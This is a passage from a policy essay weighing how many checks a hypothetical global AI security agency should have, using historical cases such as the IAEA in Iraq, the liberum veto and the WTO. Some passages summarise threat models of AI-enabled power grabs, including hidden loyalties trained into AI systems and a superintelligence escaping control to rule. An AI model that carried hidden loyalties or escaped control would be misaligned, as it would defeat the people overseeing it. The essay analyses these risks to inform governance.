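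Five hundred inspectors could keep a constant watch on only about 50 sites if they worked in pairs, because staffing one post day and night takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness. That would leave nobody to examine code or visit undeclared sites.

The founders still have to decide how many of the 24 states must agree to a pause and whether any one of them can block it. They also have to decide how long a pause can last, who can appeal it, who pays the inspectors, and what happens if a developer refuses to stop.

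## The case of too few checks on a global AI security institution

The founders of the imaginary agency might trust it with a steady income, its own computers and the right to act quickly and in secret. Each of these would help it to stop a dangerous AI system, but together they might leave nobody able to restrain the agency.

Unchecked power does not always end in disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone arguing that concentrated power leads to catastrophe has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The danger of each check the founders remove therefore depends partly on what the member states could still do to correct the institution without it.

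Suppose the agency starts with a full set of checks and no computing power of its own. Its 24 members vote on its budget every year, and 13 of them must approve each pause in training. The agency shows the board its evidence, and a developer can appeal to an independent tribunal. A pause ends after 90 days unless the board renews it.

### Removing the checks one at a time

The members might first replace the annual budget with a fee on AI chips. If chip sales were $200 billion a year, a 0.1% fee would raise $200 million, or $400,000 for each of the 500 inspectors. The members could no longer threaten to cut the budget, but they could still vote against a pause, turn inspectors away at the border or leave the institution. They might even keep some control of the money, because national customs offices would probably collect the fee. The Great Elector became independent of the Estates only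 after his own officials collected the taxes.

The fee would also give the agency a reason to be lenient with the industry it inspects, because it would lose income if it persuaded the world to build fewer data centres.

Next, the members give the agency a large computing centre so that it can test models without relying on what companies tell it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has similarly suggested that a global authority might keep nuclear weapons in reserve in case a country secretly rearmed. At first the members would lose little, because the country that hosts the centre could cut off its electricity. But if the agency began to train models more capable than anyone else's, the members' own experts might no longer be able to judge what it was doing. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) is about authority across this kind of gap in ability. It cites a classification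 by Han, who thinks the most pressing problems arise where decisions about AI are binding but not democratic, as the agency's would be.

The computing centre would also be an attractive target for a small group seeking power. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how AI could help a few people take over a country. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Developers could train a hidden loyalty into systems that other people later use. Anyone with sole access to the best models would have a large advantage in planning, hacking and designing weapons. Davidson and his colleagues want AI systems to follow the law rather than one person, outsiders to test them for hidden loyalties, and several groups to have access to the strongest models. An agency with a monopoly on the largest training runs would violate the last of these recommendations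 from the start.

The third check to be lost is the board's right to see the evidence. The agency could have honest reasons for secrecy, since a description of a dangerous ability may help somebody reproduce it. But the board would then vote on pauses without knowing whether they were justified. A government that suspected an abuse could not prove it to the other 23, and the tribunal would have little to examine. The members would keep their votes and their right to leave, but would find it much harder to agree on using them.

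In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of al-Qaeda supporters, and governments froze his assets. He could not see the evidence or challenge it before an independent body at the UN. In 2008 the European Court of Justice ruled that the European Union's freeze violated his rights, and the following year the Council created an ombudsperson to review such cases. Kadi was removed from the list in 2012. No court had authority over the Council, but it relied on governments to carry out its decisions, and their courts could object. An agency that could act through its own AI systems would need governments less, which would weaken this check.

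Finally, the members let the director order a pause at once, with no vote, time limit or appeal. The director may have to halt a training run within hours, faster than 24 governments are likely to agree, but the order can still be reviewed afterwards. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does this for emergency changes. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends end dates for the AI systems that governments adopt in a crisis, along with public reporting and independent boards that can withdraw permission.

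Immanuel Kant would probably have called the agency despotic at this point, even if the director behaved well. Fang explains in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* that Kant thought a government was despotic if the same person made the laws and carried them out, because that person could change a rule while applying it. The members could now only disobey, leave or use force.

### Emergencies that do not end

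The economist Robert Higgs argued in 1987 that emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency. He studied the United States from the depression of the 1890s to the early 1980s, including both world wars and the New Deal. In each crisis the government grew abruptly, and afterwards it shrank only part of the way back, a pattern Higgs called the ratchet effect. New programmes had staff and supporters who did not want to lose them, and voters got used to taxes and controls they would once have rejected. The next crisis then began with a larger government in place.

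Later figures fit this account better for rules than for staffing. Federal employment rose from 1.9 million in 1950 to 3 million in 2024, but the population more than doubled, so the number of federal employees per person fell. The Federal Register, which publishes the government's rules and notices, grew from 9,500 pages to more than 90,000. If rules are harder to reverse than staffing, the ratchet is a particular danger for an agency whose main power is to give orders.

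An end date helps only if someone other than the director decides whether to renew the order. An American national emergency lapses after a year unless the president extends it, and in 2025 the government was still extending one that President Carter had declared over Iran in 1979. AI makes this problem worse because the danger may have no clear end, unlike a war that ends when one side surrenders. People will still know how to build a dangerous model, so a director could honestly say every year that the emergency continued.

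### When rulers no longer need people

Even rulers who escape every formal check have needed many people to work for them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this need may do more than elections to keep governments responsive. A government funded by taxes on its people's work benefits when they are educated and productive. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and even the most brutal government needs police and clerks, who can desert or work slowly.

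AI could end this dependence. If machines did most of the work, governments would collect most of their revenue from the profits of AI. Automated police and weapons would not refuse orders, and automated offices would not need clerks. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without anyone planning it. Governments would adopt AI because it is cheaper than staff, because rival countries are using it, and because AI systems, if they stay under control, do not take bribes or build up power of their own.

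Acemoglu and Robinson's theory does not easily explain South Korea and Taiwan. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest an explanation for these cases, which is that authoritarian governments there had to invest in education and the rule of law, and this helped bring democracy two generations later. If that is right, a government that can grow its economy with AI does not need to create an educated public that might one day replace it.

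Oil states suggest what happens when a government does not depend on its people's work. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on the use of AI, states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a great deal of oil money on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues claim more carefully that oil money lets a government buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, while people who pay no tax take less part in politics. Such people may live well and still have no way to refuse what their rulers decide. Oil money does not determine the outcome, since Norway remained a democracy after finding oil, but Norway already had strong parties, courts and trade unions when the oil began to flow.

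Armies may be the most important case. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a dictator with a loyal army of drones and robots could put down any uprising. They add that such an army might make coups more likely, because an insider or a hacker could take control of the systems that run it.

The imaginary agency needs its 500 inspectors, though it never needed citizens as taxpayers or soldiers. Any inspector could warn a government about an unlawful order. If AI systems did the inspecting, the agency could constantly watch far more than 50 sites, but hardly any staff would be left to object. AI would also weaken the outside checks, because people who have lost influence over their own government cannot make it restrain the agency.

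*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues, to the contrary, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. AI agents can cross borders and break laws, and the threat of punishment does not deter them as it deters people. Automation would also leave these states with many unemployed and angry citizens. AI that nobody can control would cause trouble for a despot, but the citizens could not control it either, and workers whom the economy no longer needs cannot pressure a government by striking.

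### The case for accepting the risk

Some people would accept an authority this strong because they think the alternative could be worse. In 2019 Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most balls drawn so far have been good or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that discovers it.

Suppose somebody found an easy way for one person to destroy a city. If one person in a million wanted to do so, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide, and stopping nine tenths of them would still leave 800 cities destroyed. Bostrom argues that surviving this would require every country to watch its people closely enough to catch almost anyone preparing an attack. It would also require an authority that could make every country do so, because a country that refused, even out of respect for privacy, would endanger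 everyone else.

Bostrom also gives reasons for not waiting. Building such institutions takes years, while instructions for a new weapon could spread in days. Governments lived with the threat of nuclear war for decades without getting rid of the weapons. A careful project in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny, because frightened governments would otherwise build something worse in a crisis. But Bostrom does not say that strong global policing would be good overall, and he accepts that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, there might be no other system left as an example of a better way.

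For now, AI needs much less policing than the city-destroying weapon, because training an advanced model takes many chips and inspectors can find a large data centre. This may not last. A chip in the draft treaty's example costs about $30,000 and can perform roughly 3 × 10²² operations in a year at full speed. If the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling threefold a year, in a little over three years that single chip could train, in a year of running, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today. The agency would then have to track individual chips, and its work would start to resemble the policing that Bostrom described.

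Dismantling AI chips and the factories that supply them might be an alternative to close policing. Scher and colleagues note that a country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They prefer to keep the chips and rely on inspection, partly because governments are more likely to accept that. Dismantling the chips and factories would be extremely expensive, but it would allow the agency to be slower and less powerful.

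Bostrom's argument supports a capable authority, which need not be unchecked. He suggests surveillance that works only if several independent parties agree, each seeing only the information it needs. The agency could similarly show its secret evidence to a few judges. An urgent order cannot wait for 13 governments, but those judges could review it the following week.

### A tyranny nobody could leave

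Kant feared in the 1790s that a single power ruling the world would become "a soulless despotism" and then fall into anarchy. He preferred a federation of separate states, even though they might fight. Fang finds two reasons why Kant thought a world state would be worse than a national one. First, national rulers have to leave people some freedom for trade and industry, or their rivals will overtake them, but a world ruler would have no rivals. Second, a world state's business would be so remote from daily life that people would stop discussing it, so public opinion could not restrain the ruler.

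Kleingeld's *Approaching Perpetual Peace* disputes the standard view that Kant rejected the ideal of a world federation. Fang takes her to mean that Kant opposed only a world state created by force. If so, his objection would not apply to an agency that governments joined freely. Fang replies that Kant thought most states had begun in violence, and judged them by how they currently governed.

Kant used the term "universal monarchy". The historian Franz Bosbach, whom Fang cites, found that people in that period used it for a supreme power entitled to regulate and coerce all the states of Europe. An agency that could halt any country's AI development without review would come fairly close to that, though it would govern only one technology and be much less than a world state.

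The economist Bryan Caplan drew similar fears from the history of 20th-century totalitarianism. In a post on Econlib (2005), he observed that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. Hitler's fell in a war, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin's death, and China loosened its controls after Mao's. To last, such a regime needs successors who still believe in it. It has to let future leaders learn from freer countries to avoid falling dangerously behind, but what those leaders learn may destroy their belief in the regime. A totalitarian world government would not have this problem, because there would be no freer countries. Caplan also feared any technology that made succession easier, which might include an AI system that went on carrying out a dead ruler's wishes.

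In a later Econlib post (2008), Caplan guessed that there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% a century. He worried that exaggerated fears of some other catastrophe would lead people to create such a government, though he said he had never lost a night's sleep over it. A writer on The Volokh Conspiracy shares the worry, but guesses that even if a world government existed, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50%.

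The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people could not escape a world government by moving away. Leaving was the main protection that Clastres's forest peoples and Scott's hill peoples had against their rulers. Moving abroad would not protect an AI developer from an agency that could give orders in every country.

These arguments apply only partly to an agency that governs nothing but AI. Its member countries would still have their own laws, newspapers and elections, so people could see how other countries lived. The fears of Kant and Caplan would be much more relevant if AI came to run most of the world's economies and armies, because whoever controlled AI would then control nearly everything else.

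### Few checks and little power

Even with all four checks gone, the imaginary agency might not be a despotic Leviathan, because it has 500 inspectors and no soldiers. If the American government turned the inspectors away at the airport, the director could complain but could hardly force the government to let them in. In dealing with a country like that, the agency would be closer to a paper Leviathan.

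An agency with few checks and little capacity could still do serious harm to weaker countries. Suppose its director orders a data centre in Kenya to stop training a model, on evidence that nobody else may see. If the United States and its allies then stop selling chips to Kenya, the company that owns the data centre may have to close. The same order against an American company would achieve nothing unless the American government chose to enforce it. The agency would therefore treat weak states arbitrarily and be harmless to strong ones, much as a paper Leviathan treats its own poor and rich.

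To dominate everyone, the agency would need a source of power that its strongest members could not take away. Income from chip fees would not be enough, because those members could cut off the chips or the payments. AI systems far more capable than those members' own might be enough.

### When the despot is a member

A powerful member might find it easier to capture the agency than to defy it. A government that wants to stop a rival has to win over 12 others as long as a pause needs 13 votes, but only the director once the director can act alone. That government could then use the agency's inspectors to study the rival's data centres, and have the director cite secret evidence to halt the rival's training while its own continued.

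Governments could have strong reasons to try. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a country with a decisive lead in superintelligence could make itself the world's first ruler. They quote President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so other countries might not know how far behind they were.

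Some doubt that such a lead would be decisive. Rendall and his colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countries could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. Others expect spies to carry the leader's secrets to its rivals. A captured agency would weaken both protections. It could ban the rivals' defensive AI as too dangerous, and its inspectors would spy for only one side.

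The member's government would then be the despot, and the agency would be one of its tools. If that government was democratic, its voters might still restrain it, but people in the other 23 countries would have no vote in its elections.

Rendall and colleagues add that a superintelligence that escaped human control might itself become the ruler. An agency that trained one to police everybody else's AI would be taking the risk it was set up to prevent.

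## The case of too many checks on a global AI security institution

Founders who feared that somebody might capture the agency could give its members more power to check it. They could let any of the 24 states on the imaginary board block a pause in training, or require several reviews before an order takes effect. They could also leave the budget under national control and let each government choose which inspectors to admit. These checks would make it much harder for a powerful member to turn the agency against a rival, but they might also leave it unable to stop anyone.

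### What a veto costs

Suppose the evidence for a pause is good, but each of the 24 members has a 5% chance of blocking the order, independently of the others. A government might misread the evidence, or its ambassador might not get instructions in time. The order passes only if all 24 members let it through, which has a probability of 0.95²⁴, or 29%. Even if the governments were so reasonable that each blocked only one good order in a hundred, the probability would be 0.99²⁴, or 79%, and the board would still block about one good order in five.

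Real governments protect their allies, so they do not decide independently. If the members formed three blocs of eight and each bloc refused 5% of good orders, 86% would pass, since there would be three chances of a refusal instead of 24. But a bloc would refuse nearly every order against its own companies. The agency could then pause training only in countries that nobody on the board wanted to protect.

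The table compares a veto with two other voting rules. In the "no alliances" column, each member opposes a good order 5% of the time. In the "eight allies" column, eight members always oppose a good order and the other 16 each oppose it 5% of the time. In the last column, the order is bad, but the evidence is so unclear that each member is as likely to approve it as not.

| Votes needed out of 24 | Good order, no alliances | Good order, eight allies opposed | Bad order, unclear evidence |
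|---|---|---|---|
| 24 (any member can veto) | 29% | 0% | Almost 0% |
| 16 (two thirds) | Almost 100% | 44% | 8% |
| 13 (simple majority) | Almost 100% | 99% | 42% |

A two-thirds rule works well when states make scattered mistakes, but eight states that vote as a bloc need only one more vote to block an order. A simple majority rule almost always prevents the bloc from stopping an order, but it also lets through far more bad orders.

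The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives only the United States and China a veto. If each blocked 5% of good orders, 90% would pass. But most leading developers are in those two countries, so each country has the most reason to block the orders that matter most.

A slow review can have the same effect as refusing to act. Suppose a training run lasts 100 days and inspectors find a problem on day 20. If a technical panel, the board and a tribunal then take 30 days each, any order arrives on day 110, when the developer has finished the model and perhaps copied it elsewhere. Requiring the developer to pause training during the review would prevent this, but a slow review would then cost the developer money.

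### The cost of deciding and the cost of being overruled

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock worked out a general way to choose a voting rule in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagined a person who has to choose the rule before knowing which decisions will come up. If N people must agree before the group can act, that person expects two kinds of cost:

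total cost = C(N) + D(N)

C(N) is the harm to the person from decisions that go against their interests. It falls as N rises and reaches zero when everyone must agree, because the person can then refuse anything harmful. D(N) is the time and effort needed to reach agreement, which rises with N. The best rule sets N to minimize C(N) + D(N).

Buchanan and Tullock expected D(N) to rise very steeply near unanimity. If a proposal needs only some members' consent, its supporters can turn to another member when one asks too much. Under unanimity they need everyone's consent, so each member can hold out for better terms, and the most stubborn get the best ones. A government with no objection to a pause might therefore block it to win a trade concession. The 5% in the example could not stay the same under every rule, because a veto gives members a new reason to refuse.

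At the other extreme, a decision takes the least time and effort when one person makes it. Buchanan and Tullock's chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making* calls this the element of truth in the idea that dictatorships are efficient. But C(N) is then high for everyone else.

They thought the voting rule should depend on the decision. People would want near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their established rights, and would accept a smaller majority for most others. An AI agency could follow this advice by letting a simple majority order a 30-day pause but requiring far more votes to destroy a company's chips. LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, which reviewed 49 proposals for new AI bodies, left open whether such a body should decide by consensus or by simple majority.

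The theory fits an AI agency imperfectly, because governments already know a lot about their future positions. American and Chinese officials can expect most of the important orders to concern their own companies, so they will be especially concerned about being overruled and will ask for vetoes. Kenya has no leading developer, so its officials may worry more about an accident abroad that nobody had the authority to prevent.

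A veto would not prevent the harm behind that worry. Buchanan and Tullock noted in *The Rule of Unanimity* that a group also loses when it fails to act together and joint action would have helped. A veto would protect Kenya from the agency's orders, but if every member had one, Kenya would be exposed to any developer that another member chose to protect.

### Two states that could not act

The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, once one of the largest states in Europe, required unanimity in its parliament, the Sejm. Any of its roughly 170 deputies could end a session and cancel everything it had passed, a right known as the *liberum veto*. A deputy used it in 1652 to stop a session from being extended, and other deputies later did the same. If each of 170 deputies had a 1% chance of objecting, only 18% of sessions would succeed.

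The record was better than that at first and then worse. Of about 150 sessions of the Sejm between 1573 and 1763, roughly a third passed no laws. Under Augustus III, who reigned from 1733 to 1763, only one session passed any. Russia and Prussia had learned that they could keep their neighbour weak cheaply, because they needed to bribe only one deputy. In 1717 the Sejm limited the army to 24,000 men. By 1740 Prussia, with a much smaller population, had an army of about 80,000.

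Nobles could get round the veto by forming a "confederation", whose sessions decided by majority. Russia, Prussia and Austria took large pieces of the country in 1772. The Sejm abolished the veto in 1791, but Russia invaded the following year, and by 1795 the three powers had divided up the rest. The nobles' dislike of paying taxes and earlier wars that had ruined much of the country also contributed to the collapse, but the veto made these other problems very hard to fix in time.

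The United States had a different problem under its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, which took effect in 1781. Congress could declare war and sign treaties, but it could not tax. It had to ask the 13 states for money, and they often did not pay. In 1786 it asked for $3.8 million and, according to the legal scholar Calvin Johnson, received $663. Its army had at most about 700 men. When indebted farmers in Massachusetts rebelled in 1786, private lenders in Boston paid for most of the force that put them down.

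The American Congress had no power to tax. It tried to get its own income from a 5% duty on imports, but changing the Articles required every state to agree. Rhode Island's refusal in 1782 defeated the first attempt, and New York blocked a later version. The Sejm, by contrast, had the power to tax and raise armies, but its own members and their foreign paymasters stopped it from using that power.

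The Americans ignored the rule in the Articles of Confederation that every state had to approve an amendment. The constitution of 1787 took effect once nine states had ratified it, and Rhode Island joined only in 1790. Governments could likewise start an AI agency without waiting for every country to join. But if the United States or China stayed out, the agency could not inspect many of the most important data centres.

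### What happened when inspectors gained access to Iraq

International organisations have often had one of these two problems, and sometimes both. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not use civilian nuclear material to build them. It has a professional inspectorate and a board of 35 countries, which decides most questions by majority vote.

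Before 1991 the IAEA's inspectors in Iraq could look only at what Iraq had declared. They visited the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year, but the declared areas covered little more than a quarter of the site, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992). Elsewhere, Iraq was working on a bomb. The Washington Institute estimates that the secret programme cost $10–15 billion and employed about 20,000 people. In an interview with PNNL, an American government laboratory, one inspector said the IAEA had not failed, because it had no right to enter most of the buildings. That is a fair defence of the agency, since its member states had chosen those limits, but Iraq's neighbours were still in danger.

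After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors access to any place, person or document. *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004) describes how a team that began with three professionals used surprise visits and swabs of dust to uncover most of Iraq's nuclear programme, despite Iraq's efforts to hide it. By early 1994 the team had dealt with the banned equipment and material, a job the Council had expected to take 45 days. Baute ran the IAEA's Iraq office, so he had reason to think well of its work, but later searches supported its main findings.

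The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. On 7 March 2003, after 247 inspections at 147 sites, the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, but that it wanted more time. The United States and its allies invaded that month. The IAEA now had the powers it had lacked before 1991, and it reached the right answer, but it could not make the United States and its allies wait for it to finish.

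### North Korea and Iran: finding a breach without stopping it

As early as 1992, IAEA inspectors noticed that North Korea's account of its plutonium work did not match their own findings. They asked for a special inspection, the government refused, and in April 1993 the IAEA's board declared North Korea in breach. UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), written by Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's inspectorate, explains that the IAEA cannot physically stop a country from diverting nuclear material. Its main tool is reporting breaches to other governments and the Security Council.

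A deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium reactor in 1994. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea sent the inspectors away and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007 but have been absent since April 2009, so the IAEA monitors the country by satellite. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that North Korea may have assembled about 60 warheads. In a September 2026 statement to the IAEA's board, the EU (2026) objected to Russian officials now calling North Korea's disarmament a "closed issue". Russia can veto any new Security Council sanctions.

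Iran had accepted many inspections before it closed its most sensitive sites. It gave inspectors wider access under a 2015 agreement in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to break the agreement's limits the next year. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran has not let inspectors into them since. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that nobody outside Iran could account for its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade.

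The IAEA has the staff to resume monitoring in Iran. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while under threat* (2026), the agency told its members in November that it could do so at short notice. Iran replied that it could not discuss this while the American president was threatening further attacks. It also asked the IAEA to ensure that nobody misused information about its nuclear programme. Iran may be using the threats as an excuse, but they are real. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) notes that a new war, which began on 28 February 2026, brought more strikes on nuclear facilities.

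This is a warning for an AI agency whose members might use force to carry out its decisions. A government has good reason to keep an inspector out if it expects the inspector's map of its data centres to be used to target bombs or cyberattacks.

Majority voting on the IAEA's board has made some difference. In November 2025 the Russian Federation (2025) argued that nothing in the latest report on Iran warranted a resolution. The next day the board passed one by 19 votes to 3, with 12 abstentions. A Russian veto would have blocked the resolution, but passing it did not open the sites to inspectors.

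### A treaty without inspectors and a court without judges

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing or keeping biological weapons, but it created no body to inspect them. After signing it, the Soviet Union built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and no international inspector had the right to check their account.

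Negotiators spent the late 1990s drafting a protocol to add inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, and its representative argued that inspections would put "national security and confidential business information at risk" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). The talks required consensus, so they stopped. AI companies could make the same objection to inspectors who want to see their models' weights, the internal numbers that a competitor could copy.

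Each member of the Biological Weapons Convention still has to judge the others' compliance by its own means, according to UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023). This favours countries with large intelligence services. The convention's 2023 budget was $2.1 million, which covered a four-person support unit. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons spent more than $32 million on verification and inspections in 2022.

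A working group has been trying since 2022 to strengthen the convention, again by consensus. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reported in August that delegates had settled or nearly settled 93.5% of the text, with five working days left. UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) lists those days as 7 to 11 December 2026. An Italian ambassador who had chaired the conference that set up the group warned that the process might implode without agreement. Even an agreement would lead only to further discussion of verification, not to inspectors.

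The World Trade Organization (WTO) had a working enforcement system but lost part of it. Before 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling. The WTO reversed this rule, so a ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, rejected it. Governments could appeal to a standing body of seven judges, three of whom heard each case.

But appointing a judge still required consensus. The United States complained that the judges had exceeded their authority and missed deadlines, and it blocked new appointments. In December 2019 the number of judges fell to one, too few to hear a case. Since then, a government that loses a case has been able to keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body with no judges. The EU, China and others set up a substitute in 2020, which now covers more than 50 WTO members but not the United States.

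The WTO's founders removed the veto over rulings but left one over appointments to its appeals body, which was enough to stop that body from working. The designers of an AI agency would have to look for vetoes over similarly routine matters, such as the choice of a director, the annual budget and inspectors' visas.

| Case | What the body lacked | What others blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | Right to visit undeclared sites | Little, within its narrow rights |
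| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Means to enforce its findings | Access from 1998 to 2002; time to finish in 2003 |
| North Korea | Means to force entry | Special inspection in 1993; all access since 2009 |
| Iran since June 2025 | Means to force entry | Access to the bombed sites |
| Biological weapons | Inspectors of any kind | The 2001 plan to create them |
| WTO appeals | Little until 2019 | Appointment of judges |

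An institution that is blocked needs a different remedy from one that lacks capacity. More money and staff would help the Biological Weapons Convention if its members agreed to inspections, but they would not get inspectors into Iran's bombed sites. Blocking can also turn into a lack of capacity, as happened in Poland, because an institution that cannot act struggles to keep good staff or justify its budget.

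### Paper or absent?

An AI agency would be a paper Leviathan if it had a charter, a headquarters and 500 inspectors but could not get its board to approve an order. It would have recognition without control, like Colombia's government in its ungoverned provinces. The Leviathan would be absent if no such agency existed. Too many checks can produce either result, depending on when governments demand them.

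If countries demand the checks while negotiating, there may never be a treaty. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, and insisted that no country should be able to veto punishment for breaking the rules. The Soviet Union refused. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, recounts how such plans failed for atomic energy and aviation, leaving only more modest oversight of both. The biological weapons protocol also failed before any inspectors were hired.

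If governments sign the treaty but keep their vetoes, the result is a paper Leviathan. This may suit them, because they can tell worried voters that they have joined an international agency while their companies carry on as before. Politicians in paper Leviathans often gain from the state's weakness in the same way, so there may be little pressure to reform the agency.

An agency that began as a Paper Leviathan could also become almost an Absent one. The WTO's appeals body still exists in the treaty, but it has no judges to hear appeals. If the members of an AI agency stopped paying its inspectors, the agency would soon differ from an Absent Leviathan only in law.

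### Why a body on paper may do harm

The most obvious danger is false assurance. Anyone who took Iraq's regular inspections before 1991 as proof of good behaviour was badly wrong.

Suppose somebody thinks there is a 20% chance that a country has a secret AI project, and inspectors can see only a quarter of the places where it might be. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 16%. A careful reader of the inspectors' report would hardly change that estimate, but a minister or an investor might hear only that the country had passed inspection. Such people might then drop other precautions, such as intelligence work or limits on chip sales, which would have done more to reduce the risk.

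Selective enforcement is another danger. According to Heinonen's review for UNIDIR, the IAEA's board dealt with eight breaches between 1991 and 2011. The board sent four to the Security Council for action and two for information only, and it did not report Egypt's or South Korea's at all. There were reasons for treating countries differently. South Korea, for example, had reported its own experiments, and the enrichment work involved only milligrams of uranium. But Heinonen accepts that the differences could raise questions about consistency.

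Vetoes would make such differences much larger. If each of 24 members blocked every order against its own allies and 1% of other good orders, an order against a country with no allies would have a 79% chance of passing, while an order against any member's ally would have no chance. The agency might then have a respectable record of pauses, but all of them in countries that could not have built the most dangerous systems. Those countries would have good reason to see the agency as a tool of the others, and might leave.

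### Promises between companies and governments

Without an agency, national laws would still partly restrain AI developers, as would the promises that companies and governments already make each other. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep those risks below limits the companies set themselves. The White House pledge of September 2026 also leaves the checking to the companies.

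This is order by norms, the only kind an absent Leviathan has. AI companies face public accusations, much as ambitious Tiv did. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before publishing full safety information. Google denied breaking them. The accusation may have embarrassed the company, but nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

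Norms work best when people can see what others are doing. The Tiv lived in villages, where a man could hardly hide his wealth or his followers, but AI developers train their models in private. Chatham House, a research institute in London, notes that most regulators lack the computing power to test advanced models independently, so they rely on what developers report or choose to share. A company that suspects its rivals of cutting corners has a reason to do the same, much as Hobbes thought distrust could lead peaceful people to strike first.

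Unlike the Tiv's norms, which kept anyone from becoming powerful, voluntary AI promises leave very powerful companies and governments in place. Those governments prevent a central authority from forming. Chatham House thinks the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on its AI industry, and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights. Each may also fear what the other would do with a strong agency, much as the Tiv feared a ruler.

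### Can a weak body grow?

Some people would accept a weak agency as a beginning, and the IAEA's history supports their case. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, governments agreed in 1997 on the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Heinonen notes that none of the eight states whose breaches reached the IAEA's board had the protocol in force at the time. Governments would have found it much harder to add these powers if there had been no inspectorate already.

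But institutions do not grow stronger automatically. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors after more than fifty years, and the WTO's powers shrank. The IAEA gained its new powers because inspectors uncovered a serious failure before Iraq had built a bomb. Chatham House expects that lasting rules for AI may also emerge only from a crisis. Waiting for one would be reasonable if the world could recover from it, but an agency set up to prevent loss of control cannot count on that.

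A weak inspectorate can still be useful before it grows, because it can report what it finds. Member states did not openly challenge the technical findings of the IAEA's staff in any of the eight cases, even when they disagreed about what to do. The discrepancies in North Korea's plutonium account led to the 1994 deal, and inspectors then monitored the frozen reactor for eight years. North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium in the meantime and eventually got the bomb, but without the freeze it would probably have had more plutonium sooner.

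Inspectors without the power to halt a training run could similarly report that a developer had ignored a dangerous result. The developer's government might then act, or staff, customers and insurers might put pressure on the developer. A report would give them a reason to act but wouldn't guarantee that they did. In 2003, the invasion of Iraq went ahead even though the world had accurate information about the country's nuclear work. The inspectors would need the right to publish without first asking 24 governments for permission, so that their reports could reach the people who might act on them.
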